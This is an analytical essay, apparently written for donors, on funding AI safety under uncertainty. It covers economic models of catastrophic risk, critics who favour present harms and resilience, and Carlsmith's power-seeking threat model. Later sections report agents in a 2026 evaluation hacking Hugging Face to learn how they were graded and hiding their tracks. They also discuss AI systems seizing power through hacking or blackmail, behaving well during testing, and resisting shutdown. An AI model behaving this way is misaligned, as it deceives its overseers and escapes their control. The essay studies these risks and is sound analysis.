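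Climate economists have argued more formally that uncertainty can strengthen the case for action. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) examined 22 studies of how much the Earth would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. He took them to imply about a 5% chance of more than 7°C and a 1% chance of more than 10°C. After allowing for the extra carbon and methane that warming would release, he used a 5% chance of more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C over roughly two centuries. He called these numbers "wildly uncertain, unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

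Weitzman argued for acting on such numbers without waiting for better estimates. The "tail" of a probability distribution is its far end, where the rare and extreme outcomes lie. In a thin tail, like that of the bell curve, probabilities fall so quickly that an analyst can safely ignore the most extreme cases, while in a fat tail they fall slowly. Suppose that future consumption follows a bell curve whose width people must estimate from past data. The true width might be greater than the data suggest, so a careful analyst has to average over many bell curves, some very wide. The result is Student's t distribution, which has a fat tail. More data would make the tail thinner, but no finite amount would remove the problem, because catastrophes are rare and the data contain few of them.

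Weitzman combined this with a standard assumption, that an extra unit of consumption matters more to people who have less. In his model its value at consumption level C is C^(−η), where a larger η means a stronger aversion to risk. If y is the natural logarithm of future consumption, and today's consumption is 1, this value is e^(−ηy). Apart from a discount for time, its average over all possible futures is

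∫ e^(−ηy) f(y) dy

where f(y) is the probability density of y. As consumption approaches zero, y goes to minus infinity and e^(−ηy) grows exponentially. The bell curve falls even faster, so the integral is finite. Student's t falls only as a power of y, so the integral is infinite. Weitzman called this the "dismal theorem". On a literal reading, people today should give up almost anything to guarantee one more unit of consumption in the distant future.

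Weitzman didn't take the infinity literally, and avoided it by putting a finite value on the survival of civilisation, much as governments put a value on a human life. His result then depended on that value, which he presumed to be very large. He concluded that, other things being equal, the more "speculative and fuzzy" the small probabilities of disaster are, the less a risk-averse person can ignore them. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to these basic ideas than to the particular mathematics. Open Philanthropy's staff made essentially the same inference about AI.

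William Nordhaus of Yale, who pioneered the economics of climate change, objected to several parts of the argument. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) explained that if losing all consumption were infinitely bad, society would have to pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid whether the chance of a collision was one in ten billion or far smaller, with a million zeros after the decimal point. Nobody behaves like this, and Nordhaus proposed treating such an outcome as extremely bad but not infinitely so.

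Nordhaus also showed that a fat tail alone doesn't produce the dismal result. In a simplified version of the model, risk aversion (η) has to exceed 1 + k, where a smaller k means a fatter tail. He estimated k from falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. If k is 3, roughly the middle of his estimates, η has to be more than 4, which is higher than economists normally observe. He also used 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core data to argue that doubling carbon dioxide would not warm the planet by more than about 12°C.

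These replies work less well for AI. Advanced AI has no equivalent of the ice-core record from which to derive an upper limit, and past recessions and wars are a poor guide to an event that could kill everyone. Nordhaus himself ended with a list of possible catastrophes that deserve careful attention, including "robotic enslavement", asteroids and financial meltdowns.

His most important objection for a donor was that the dismal theorem describes how bad the future might be, but not what anyone could do about it. If the worst asteroids would destroy the Earth and nothing could stop them, the damage they would do should not affect the choice of policy, because it would be the same under every policy. Likewise, a terrible and plausible AI catastrophe is a reason to fund a particular project only if the project changes the catastrophe's probability or severity.

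### Jones's estimate of what society should spend

Weitzman gave no figure for how much people should spend to avoid a catastrophe of this kind. Stanford economist Charles Jones gave one for AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He started from the value that American government agencies place on preventing one death when they set safety rules, which is about $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person in the United States (about $85,000). If the danger lies somewhere in the next 20 years, people could spread the payment over that time at $5,000 a year each. That is a little under 6% of GDP, and Jones's round figure is 5%.

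He compared this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP, mostly by reducing economic activity, in response to a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3%. He acknowledged that nobody had shown that 4% was the right amount. His calculation counts only people already alive, so it doesn't depend on any view about future generations. Shulman and Thornley similarly argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more government spending on catastrophic risks.

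The $100,000 is what a person should pay to remove the whole 1% risk. Real spending might remove only some of it, so Jones built a model in which people choose how much of their income to spend on safety. They lose some consumption now and gain a better chance of living out the rest of their lives. If they spend a share x of GDP each year, the probability of extinction is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−ax)

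Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, and φ is the fraction of it that spending could ever remove. The number *a* sets how quickly spending removes that fraction. Jones derives *a* from a more intuitive quantity, ξ, which is the share of the removable risk that would disappear if the country spent its entire GDP on safety for one year. Each dollar removes less risk than the one before.

The table gives Jones's inputs. The last column shows the best level of spending when one input changes and the others stay at baseline. With all inputs at baseline, the best level is 15.8% of GDP a year.

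| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulations | Best spending, as a share of GDP a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction without spending (δ₀) | 1% | 0 to 2% | 8.3% if the risk is 0.5%; 23.2% if it is 2% |
| Fraction of the risk that spending could remove (φ) | 50% | 0 to 100% | 5.9% if the fraction is 20%; 20.8% if it is 80% |
| Part of that fraction removed by one year's entire GDP (ξ) | 50% | 0 to 99% | 7.2% if the part is 20%; 12.5% if it is 80% |
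| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million | 8.3% at $5 million; 20.2% at $15 million |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 | 16.9% for 5 years; 10.2% for 20 years |
| Future people who count | None | None | 29.5% if they count as much as another present-day population |

In the baseline case, spending lowers the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.67%. Jones then ran 10 million simulations, drawing the first five inputs at random from the ranges in the table. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. When he let the initial risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of simulations where the best level was zero fell to 12.8%. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't give an exact figure but that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now". One per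 cent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year.

The zeros matter as much as the averages. In Jones's model it is best to spend nothing when

ξ × T × W < 1

where T is the number of years until the danger arrives and W is the value of eliminating all the removable risk, as a multiple of one year's GDP. At the baseline this comes to 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If spending is only a fifth as effective, so that ξ is 0.1, the result is 0.6 and the best level of spending is zero. A fall in the initial risk from 1% to 0.1% has the same effect. Jones has no data on ξ, which is why his simulations draw it from almost the whole range between 0 and 1.

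The baseline result also has a problem that Jones doesn't discuss. He values eliminating all the removable risk at about 60% of one year's GDP. But spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs about 158% of one year's GDP and eliminates only two-thirds of that risk, so people would pay nearly four times what they gained. This is probably because the model counts the benefits of ten years of spending but the cost of only one. If it counted all ten years of costs, the first dollar in the baseline case would buy about 42 cents' worth of safety, and the best level of spending would be zero. The best level would also be zero in many more of the simulations.

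This doesn't affect the simple $100,000 calculation, which does spread the payment over the years, or prove that society should spend nothing. Jones also gives a quick estimate that assumes instead that a 1% increase in spending lowers the risk by at least 0.01% of its current level. He multiplies that ratio, 0.01, by the 1% risk and by the value of a life, about 180 years of average consumption, and gets 1.8% of GDP. Dividing by ten to count the full cost leaves 0.18%, or about $56 billion a year, which is still about 30 times what all donors together may give to AI safety in 2026. So the same framework can support either no spending or far more than today's, depending on an assumption about effectiveness that nobody has been able to test.

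### How much risk a planner would accept

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask how much risk a planner acting for everyone's benefit would accept in return for the rapid growth that AI might bring, and how much the planner would pay to avoid that risk. They do not model the effect of spending. "P(doom)" is an informal name for the probability that AI causes human extinction or permanently deprives people of control over their future.

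They break this probability into steps. Transformative AI, which they define as AI that does every economically valuable task better than people, arrives with probability p₁. It takes over the most important decisions with probability p₂. Its goals conflict with human welfare from the start with probability p₃. If they don't, they may still go wrong later in a way that nobody can correct, with probability p₄. This gives

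p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If each step is 50% likely, the total is about 19%. Growiec and Prettner choose other sets of values to match well-known people's public statements, and the totals range from 0.01% to 95%. They stress that the individual values are only illustrations. The formula makes the scenario more definite, because it shows which steps two people with different totals might disagree about, but it adds no evidence about any of the steps.

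In Growiec and Prettner's main case, AI raises economic growth to 30% a year and the planner discounts the future at 3% a year. The planner accepts the technology only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28%. This limit depends heavily on θ, a measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which is 1.5 in the main case. The planner accepts a risk of up to 45% if θ is 1, but only about 0.001% if θ is 2. This is because there is a ceiling on how much good wealth can do only when θ is above 1, and with that ceiling even enormous wealth can't make up for a modest chance of extinction. Economists' estimates of θ mostly lie above 1, but they come from people's ordinary financial choices, and Growiec and Prettner warn that nobody knows how well such choices reflect attitudes to human extinction.

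To estimate how much consumption a planner would give up to avoid extinction, Growiec and Prettner set θ at 1, which gives lower figures. The planner would give up 87.5% of all consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. Even to avoid a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a 1% chance that the AI's goals go wrong later and it kills everyone after 50 years, the planner would give up about 25%. Growiec and Prettner contrast these sums with the tiny amounts that people now spend on AI safety, and call the underinvestment "colossal".

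That conclusion doesn't follow from the numbers alone, because they are prices for removing the risk completely, which no available project would do. To show that society spends too little on safety research, Growiec and Prettner would also need an estimate of how much risk the next billion dollars of research would remove, which their model doesn't include. In most of their cases with a realistic θ, the planner would prefer not to build the technology unless it was almost perfectly safe. A donor can't make that choice, but can pay people to argue for a ban or a delay, with a much less certain result.

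### From a society's budget to a donor's next grant

Both papers are about what a whole society should do, but a donor's choice differs in several ways, starting with the standard that spending has to meet. In a cost-benefit analysis like Jones's, a government should keep spending on safety until the last dollar saves lives at a cost of about $10 million each. GiveWell estimates that its top charities save a life for several thousand dollars. A safety programme that saved lives at $9 million each would meet the government's standard, but the same money spent on bed nets would save more than a thousand times as many people. A donor who can choose either should therefore stop funding AI safety long before a government would.

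This comparison is a little unfair to AI safety, because Jones's figures cover only the United States and an extinction would kill everyone. If a donor counts all 8 billion people instead of about 340 million Americans, each dollar does about 24 times as much good. That closes only part of the gap. To close the rest, a donor would have to believe that the next grant is much more effective than the last dollar in a government's ideal budget, or give weight to people not yet born.

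The next grant may well be that effective. Jones's optimum is for a society that has already spent hundreds of billions of dollars and used up the best opportunities. In 2016 hardly any had been tried, and a donor could choose the most promising. Small grants can also affect how others spend much larger sums. If a fellowship trains someone who later helps a government decide which AI systems to test, the benefit could far exceed the fellowship's cost. This was the strongest part of Karnofsky's case for paying to build up a field, and Jones's model leaves it out by treating all spending as a single pool.

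Donors also have less direct ways to reduce risk than governments do. Americans gave up 4% of GDP during the pandemic mostly by staying at home, which governments could order and which directly slowed the spread of the virus. A government worried about AI could tax the chips that developers need, as Jones suggests, or restrict what companies build. Donors can mostly pay for research, advice and training. A research grant prevents a catastrophe only if the researchers find a method that works, developers adopt it, it keeps working on far more capable systems, and the catastrophe would otherwise have happened. If each of these conditions had a 10% chance of being met, given the ones before it, the grant would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of making the difference. A large enough catastrophe could still make such a grant worthwhile, but that depends on numbers specific to the project and the people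 who would use its results, which can't be derived from the value of a human life.

Some grants may also make things worse. In Jones's formula, more spending never raises the risk, but Karnofsky warned in 2016 that in this field it would be "easy to do harm while trying to do good". His examples were publicity that provoked bad regulation, and research programmes that leading AI scientists disliked so much that they took the whole subject less seriously. Higher stakes also make such mistakes more harmful. If a grant is as likely to raise the chance of extinction as to lower it by the same amount, its expected benefit is zero, however many lives are at risk.

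## The case for funding known harms, resilience and measurement first

AI systems already cause harm that people can document, so a donor can fund work on harm from AI without deciding whether AI could one day cause human extinction. Some critics of extinction research would fund work on those present harms. Others would fund defences that should help whatever form the danger takes, or research to find out what the danger is before anyone spends much on reducing it.

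### Harms that people already suffer

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) explain the position of AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates how algorithms affect people's rights. They take long-term risks seriously but object to treating superintelligence as inevitable. They argue that people who assume it is coming ask only how to control it, and stop asking which AI systems they want and who should build them. They also reject the arithmetic behind much of the concern about extinction, in which even a 1% chance of extinction, multiplied by all the people who might ever live, outweighs any benefit to people alive today. They don't think human rights belong in such a calculation at all.

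AlgorithmWatch's own projects are much easier to describe than research on superintelligence. Its staff develop methods for assessing how an AI system affects fundamental rights and investigate discrimination by algorithms, the conditions of workers who train AI and the spread of data centres. During recent elections in Germany and Switzerland, they found that language models' safeguards against election misinformation did not reliably cover regional candidates. A company can fix a fault like that, and researchers can then repeat the test. The scenario and its probability are clear because the harm is already happening. The remedy is less certain because an investigation helps only if a company or government acts on it.

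Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers reached a similar conclusion in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in the magazine *Noema* in 2023. They argued that one species drives another to extinction by competing for the same resources, hunting it or changing its environment, and that AI can't do any of these on its own because it depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs. They noted that robots were improving far more slowly than software, and argued that people would become dispensable only if machines ran the mines, shipping, power stations and chip factories. Each step towards such an economy would be a "checkpoint" where people could see the danger growing and intervene. The researchers would still fund some work on extinction, especially if it is also useful now, such as detecting manipulative behaviour in AI systems, but they object to making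 extinction a global priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) doubt that the later checkpoints would stop a superintelligence, which might earn money on financial markets or persuade people to give it what it needed. The checkpoints before anyone builds such a system look more useful, but they protect people only if somebody is monitoring for them and has the power to stop development. A donor who relies on them should probably help fund that monitoring.

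Some critics argue that work on present harms would also reduce the risk of extinction. Loi and colleagues describe a chain in which human rights violations erode democracy, weakened democracies fail to cooperate, and humanity can't deal with a later existential threat. They consider this about as plausible as misaligned AI and complain that it gets far less attention. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) similarly argues that today's systems may worsen other existential risks through their social and political effects. If so, a grant against surveillance might reduce both present harms and existential risk. But nobody has estimated how likely each link in such a chain is, so a donor who rejects the AI takeover scenario as too vague can't consistently rely on this one.

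The preference for documented harms also counts against nearly every AI project, including AlgorithmWatch's. If donors should choose the harms they can count and the remedies they can check, malaria nets are a better choice. Loi and colleagues could reply that rights matter in a way that counting lives doesn't capture. That may be true, but a donor who gives for that reason is no longer choosing causes by how well defined they are.

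Experts don't divide neatly into the two camps either. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 specialists each chose the three risks out of 24 that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, at 26.8%, followed by the concentration of power at 23.5% and disinformation at 22.1%. A donor who followed this list would fund work on both present and severe harms.

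### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Many of these critics also claim that concern about extinction takes attention and money away from present harms. Richards and colleagues argue that governments can pass only so many laws a year, that researchers can study only so many problems, and that people take cues from one another about what to worry about. Loi and colleagues add that the subject suits AI companies, which can fund safety research and look responsible without changing how they make money. Loi and colleagues cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research, and a fellow it placed in the office of Martin Heinrich, one of four senators who then led the US Senate's work on AI policy. John Palfrey, president of the MacArthur Foundation, voices a similar suspicion in *Have you turned into an AI Prepper?* (2026), where he finds it a little odd that many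 of the people telling the public to worry are building the technology themselves.

Political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses in advance. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the style consistent across topics. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also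 rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they raised the rating of AI's capability to cause such harms by 0.18 points. The best evidence that the headlines distracted people from immediate harms came from the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. In that experiment, participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential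 ones, and more likely to do so.

This is good evidence against a simple version of the claim, that people who read about extinction stop caring about bias and job losses. It is much weaker evidence about funding, because survey participants can rate both dangers as serious, while a foundation has to divide a limited budget between them. The participants also read only a handful of headlines, while a foundation's staff may hear the same arguments from colleagues for years. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human traits to AI, also treats the effect on institutions' agendas and funding as an open question.

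Swoboda and colleagues looked at politics and business, and judged the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms to be largely unsupported. Investment in AI surged while people were discussing extinction, but the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. His decisions show that politicians can still attend to present harms, but they don't show what would have happened if nobody had mentioned extinction. One member of the team, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk.

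### What other foundations fund

Foundations kept giving grants to groups that work on AI's present harms after extinction became a mainstream topic. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, three months after leading AI scientists and executives signed a statement on the risk of extinction, Ford gave the League $1.33 million over three years. That November, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI in the public interest.

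In 2025, the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* announced a larger commitment, a five-year initiative by ten foundations, including Ford, Mellon, Mozilla, Packard and the Omidyar Network. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence*, each member must make grants in at least one of five areas: democracy, education, artists and culture, work, and security. MacArthur's examples for security are driverless cars and automated credit decisions, so the term here has little to do with AI escaping human control.

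Most of the money seems to pass through the members' own budgets. *10 of the Biggest U.S. Foundations Just Pooled $18 Million* (Cummings, 2026) put the shared fund at a little over $18 million in May, of which $8 million had gone to 12 organisations. In September, Humanity AI (2026) invited American non-profits to apply for another $10 million for community-led projects in education, work, and the arts and humanities.

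Other large grants aim to help people use AI well rather than to prevent harm. In October 2026 the Rockefeller Foundation announced a $50 million partnership with the OpenAI Foundation to help cities improve public services with AI. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists 163 non-profits that will share another $50 million.

Humanity AI's $500 million comes to about $100 million a year, roughly a tenth of what Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. Critics are right that the funding is uneven, but the gap doesn't show that AI safety drew money away from work on known harms, because the donors are mostly different. If Coefficient Giving stopped funding AI safety, its past choices suggest that much of the money would go to global health or biosecurity and little to campaigns against biased algorithms.

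Extinction research may still draw people away from other work. Daniel Drezner, who teaches a course on the end of the world at Tufts University's Fletcher School, argued in 2024 that few interest groups care about distant catastrophes, so a few rich donors can shape the whole debate. He argued that scholars who want to study the subject follow the grants and become reluctant to criticise their funders. Drezner dislikes much of the thinking those donors support, but he wants mainstream foundations to fund better thinking about existential risk. Humanity AI's priorities so far do not include that field.

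### Defences that help in any scenario

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, offers a different way to spend money under uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity did, and they think estimates of the chance of catastrophe rest on too little evidence to guide policy. They therefore argue that governments should prefer measures that still help, or at least do no damage, if the assumptions behind them are wrong. They call this approach resilience, which means being able to absorb a shock and keep functioning, and they sort the measures into four groups.

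| Aim | Examples | Effect if superintelligence is coming |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the foundations of democracy | A free press, fair labour markets | Still helpful |
| Build knowledge and skills | Research on AI risks, disclosure by developers, technical experts in government | Still helpful |
| Warn and defend | Early warning systems, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | Still helpful |
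| Spread AI and control over it | Open models, more competition, several regulators | Could make AI harder to control |

They describe the first three groups as "no regret" policies. This is nearly right for a government, but a donor can still regret not funding something else. Support for local newspapers, for example, is useful in almost any future but may do very little per dollar against any particular danger.

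Kapoor and Narayanan give more specific examples in a later paper, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They point out that a bioterrorist needs materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill as well as an AI system's advice. Governments can therefore require better screening of orders for synthetic biological material, track dangerous substances, and ask trusted experts to try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help so that others can close the gaps they find. All of these measures work equally well against an attacker who doesn't use AI. For cyberattacks, Kapoor and Narayanan want schools, hospitals, power grids and small government offices to get the kind of security testing that technology companies already have.

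They also explain that so little of this happens because resilience needs legislators, agencies and many private organisations to act together, and the US federal government is bad at that. A donor can pay for screening software, for example, but can't make every supplier use it. So by the three tests for choosing a cause, resilience looks neglected but not obviously tractable.

People with very different forecasts support some of the same spending. *Radical Optionality* argues for building governments' ability to respond to many possible futures, assuming that transformative AI could well arrive within ten years. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's central claim but accepts that their policies may be correct, because strong defences matter even more if the technology is more dangerous. This agreement is very useful to a donor who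 can't tell which forecast is right.

### Whether resilience would be enough

Order screening directly addresses the danger if the catastrophe is a pathogen that terrorists design with AI. It would also hinder a misaligned system about as capable as a skilled team of people, which would also need materials, money and human help. But a system far more capable than the people guarding against it could look for any route they had left open. Resilience is also partly about recovering from harm, which is impossible after extinction.

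Narayanan and Kapoor answer that organisations would catch such a failure early, because they give a new system important work only after it has proved reliable at less important work. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws, for example, its owners would shut it down long before anyone put a similar system in charge of a factory. A system might also behave well during testing in order to misbehave later, but Narayanan and Kapoor regard this as an engineering problem that developers can solve. A donor who funds resilience therefore still has to predict the scenario, because resilience is enough only if trouble appears gradually, in public, and while people can still correct it.

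An incident in 2026 partly tested this prediction. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admitted that they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise before a system's release, been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI's hacking skills could improve. But they saw the incident as support for their view that trouble appears gradually, because the agents hid their tracks badly and the public reacted fiercely to fairly small harms.

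Both conclusions seem fair, but the admission about precautions matters more to a donor. An early warning helps only if companies change what they do, and these companies had neglected known safeguards. Kapoor and Narayanan still want separate defences against particular dangers, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and military AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a non-profit research group called STABL and described resilience as the most neglected part of society's defences. They count work against misalignment as another part. This is more defensible than relying on resilience alone, particularly for open models, because nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it. A donor who pays to spread such models is therefore relying on the severe scenarios being wrong.

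A donor can manage the conflict more easily than a government can. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that policymakers pursue even the fourth group of measures, cautiously and while staying ready to change course. A donor can choose to fund only the first three groups.

### Paying first to define the risk

Another response to vagueness is to fund research that reduces it. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could help to show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers put the chance that it would hit the Earth in 2032 at about 2%, and further measurements then settled whether it would. The comparison makes AI research look somewhat easier than it is, because the astronomers knew exactly what to measure, whereas people who disagree about AI often disagree about which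 experiment would change their minds.

The value of information is how much better a decision becomes, on average, because somebody learned something first. Suppose a programme costs $1 billion and has a 20% chance of producing benefits worth $3 billion. Otherwise it produces nothing. A donor who funds it blind can expect

0.2 × $3 billion − $1 billion = −$400 million

so without more information the donor should decline, and gains nothing. Now suppose a study could reveal for certain whether the programme would work. Four times in five the donor would learn that it wouldn't, and keep the money. One time in five the donor would go ahead and gain $2 billion after costs. The average gain is

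0.2 × ($3 billion − $1 billion) = $400 million

A $10 million study that could do this would be a bargain. But $400 million is an upper limit, because it assumes perfect information, and real studies sometimes give wrong results. The table shows the value of a study that is equally likely to be right whether or not the programme works.

| What the donor does | Chance of a favourable result | Chance the programme works, given a favourable result | Average gain, before the cost of the study |
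|---|---|---|---|
| Funds the programme blind | No study | No study | −$400 million |
| Declines without a study | No study | No study | $0 |
| Buys a study that is always right | 20% | 100% | $400 million |
| Buys a study that is right 80% of the time | 32% | 50% | $160 million |
| Buys a study that is right 60% of the time | 44% | 27% | $0 |

The last study, at $10 million, is worthless to the donor even though it is more accurate than a coin toss. A favourable result would raise the programme's estimated chance of working from 20% to only 27%, and the programme needs at least a one in three chance to break even. The donor would therefore decline to fund the programme whatever the study found. Before paying for research, a donor should ask which result would change the decision and how likely that result is.

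The case for funding a good study is less sensitive to vague probabilities than the case for funding the programme itself. With the same costs and benefits, a perfect study at $10 million is worth its cost if the programme's chance of working is anywhere between 0.5% and 99%. Donors who disagree widely about that chance can therefore still agree to fund the study.

Some useful studies would be fairly easy to commission. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that very little is known about how criminals and other hostile groups use AI, and that the main database of AI incidents depends on what journalists choose to report. They also suggest joint projects between researchers with opposing views. Kapoor and colleagues plan to have STABL repeatedly test whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research, since many forecasts of explosive progress assume AI will soon improve itself. In their first tests,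 expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. If later agents succeed, donors will have reason to take those forecasts more seriously.

A test of this kind makes the scenario clearer, but the study in the example answers the harder question of whether a particular programme would work. Researchers can check whether a safety method works on current models, but they can't yet check it on a far more capable system, where a grant to prevent extinction would need it to work. Such a study might be closer to 60% accurate than 100%.

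Studies also take time. If the benefits of a successful programme fell from $3 billion to $1.2 billion while the donor waited for the result, even perfect information would be worth only $40 million.

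## How precisely the routes to catastrophe can be described

Before paying for a safeguard, a donor needs some account of how the harm would happen, which security engineers call a threat model. A useful one should identify who or what causes the harm, what that actor must be able to do, the steps that lead from there to the harm, a point where someone could intervene, and an observation that would show the account is wrong.

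Fraud with cloned voices is a simple example. Criminals need software that can copy a voice from a short recording. They find a recording of someone online, phone that person's parents using the cloned voice, pretend to be in trouble and ask for money. Banks could interrupt the fraud by holding large payments to new accounts for a day. If the software spread and reported losses stayed flat, this description would be wrong, or the danger much smaller than it sounded. A donor can act on the description without knowing how many people will lose money.

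Descriptions of AI catastrophe usually specify an actor and a capability, but they are less clear about where to intervene and what evidence would count against them. A donor who doesn't know where to intervene has nothing to fund. If no evidence could count against a description, a donor could also pay for decades to prevent something that was never going to happen.

### Carlsmith's six steps

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), by Joseph Carlsmith, who worked on existential risk at Open Philanthropy, is the best-known attempt to spell out the steps. Carlsmith describes a system that outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, hacking or political strategy. The system also makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, and it understands reasonably well what it could gain from having power over people. He then makes six claims about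 what will happen by 2070 and gives each a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true.

| Step | Probability | Running product | A reason it might not happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | AI progress may be too slow |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | Collections of specialised programs may do the same work |
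| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | Training against visible power-seeking may go a long way |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | Smaller incidents may prompt people to act first |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% | People may contain the systems even after great damage |
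| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | The future that AI systems create may turn out to be good |

Safe versions could be hard to build because developers search for a system that performs well on something they can measure, but they don't directly control or understand the objectives it ends up with. Carlsmith thought it would be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power in any situation. He was much less sure about the situations a system would actually meet, so he put the claim that safe versions would be much harder to build at only 40%.

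He didn't put much weight on the 5%. With low and high guesses for each step, the total ran from about 1% to about 40%, and his own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. Because a long list of steps can make the total artificially low, he also tried a version with only three, and again got about 5%. He would have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking that doesn't fit the six steps. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10% but didn't update the report's numbers for the separate steps, so readers can't tell which ones he had come to think more likely.

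Companies now build and sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks, so the claims in the first two rows look much more likely to be true than they did in 2021. If both were certain and nothing else changed, the overall probability would be about 10%. Most of the remaining disagreement is about whether developers can make such systems safe, and whether people could regain control if they didn't.

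The description is less detailed here. A trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is far short of the end of human control. To connect the two, Carlsmith lists ways a system might gain power, including theft, hacking, hiring or blackmailing people, and weapons, but he doesn't put them in a sequence. He says such scenarios are hard to analyse in any detail because so many people, institutions and reactions would be involved.

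He chose 2070 partly so that he and many of his readers could expect to see whether he was right, but that doesn't help a donor who has to decide this year. He also expected failures of growing severity before then, such as AI systems stealing money or seizing infrastructure, so years of heavy use without any such failures should lower the estimate. But he warns that a system with long-term goals might behave well until rebellion was worth the risk, in which case a decade without failures would be much weaker evidence.

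Researchers can partly avoid this problem by testing directly for the conditions for such deception. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) restates Carlsmith's steps as claims to compare with evidence, and separately lists "situational awareness", which means that a system knows it is an AI and can tell whether it is in training or in real use. Good behaviour in a test is more reassuring if the system can't tell that it is being tested.

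### Whether an AI would want that much power

Much of the case depends on the "instrumental convergence thesis". Money, computers and not being switched off are useful for almost any goal, so the thesis predicts that AI systems with very different goals will all try to get them. The philosopher David Thorstad thinks this moves too fast. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims:

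- Power would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals.
- Many agents will therefore pursue power.
- Many agents will pursue it so far that, if they succeed, humanity permanently loses control.

Catastrophe requires the last claim, and the other two don't imply it. For example, more money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

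People who expect catastrophe often point to experiments in which an AI learned the wrong goal. In one, an agent trained to open chests with keys learned to pursue the keys themselves, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad accepts that such errors happen, but argues that the known examples are far too mild to support predictions of catastrophe and that many involve very simple systems. Language models have a much better grasp of what people mean. He asked GPT-4o whether, if it were a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible, it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons.

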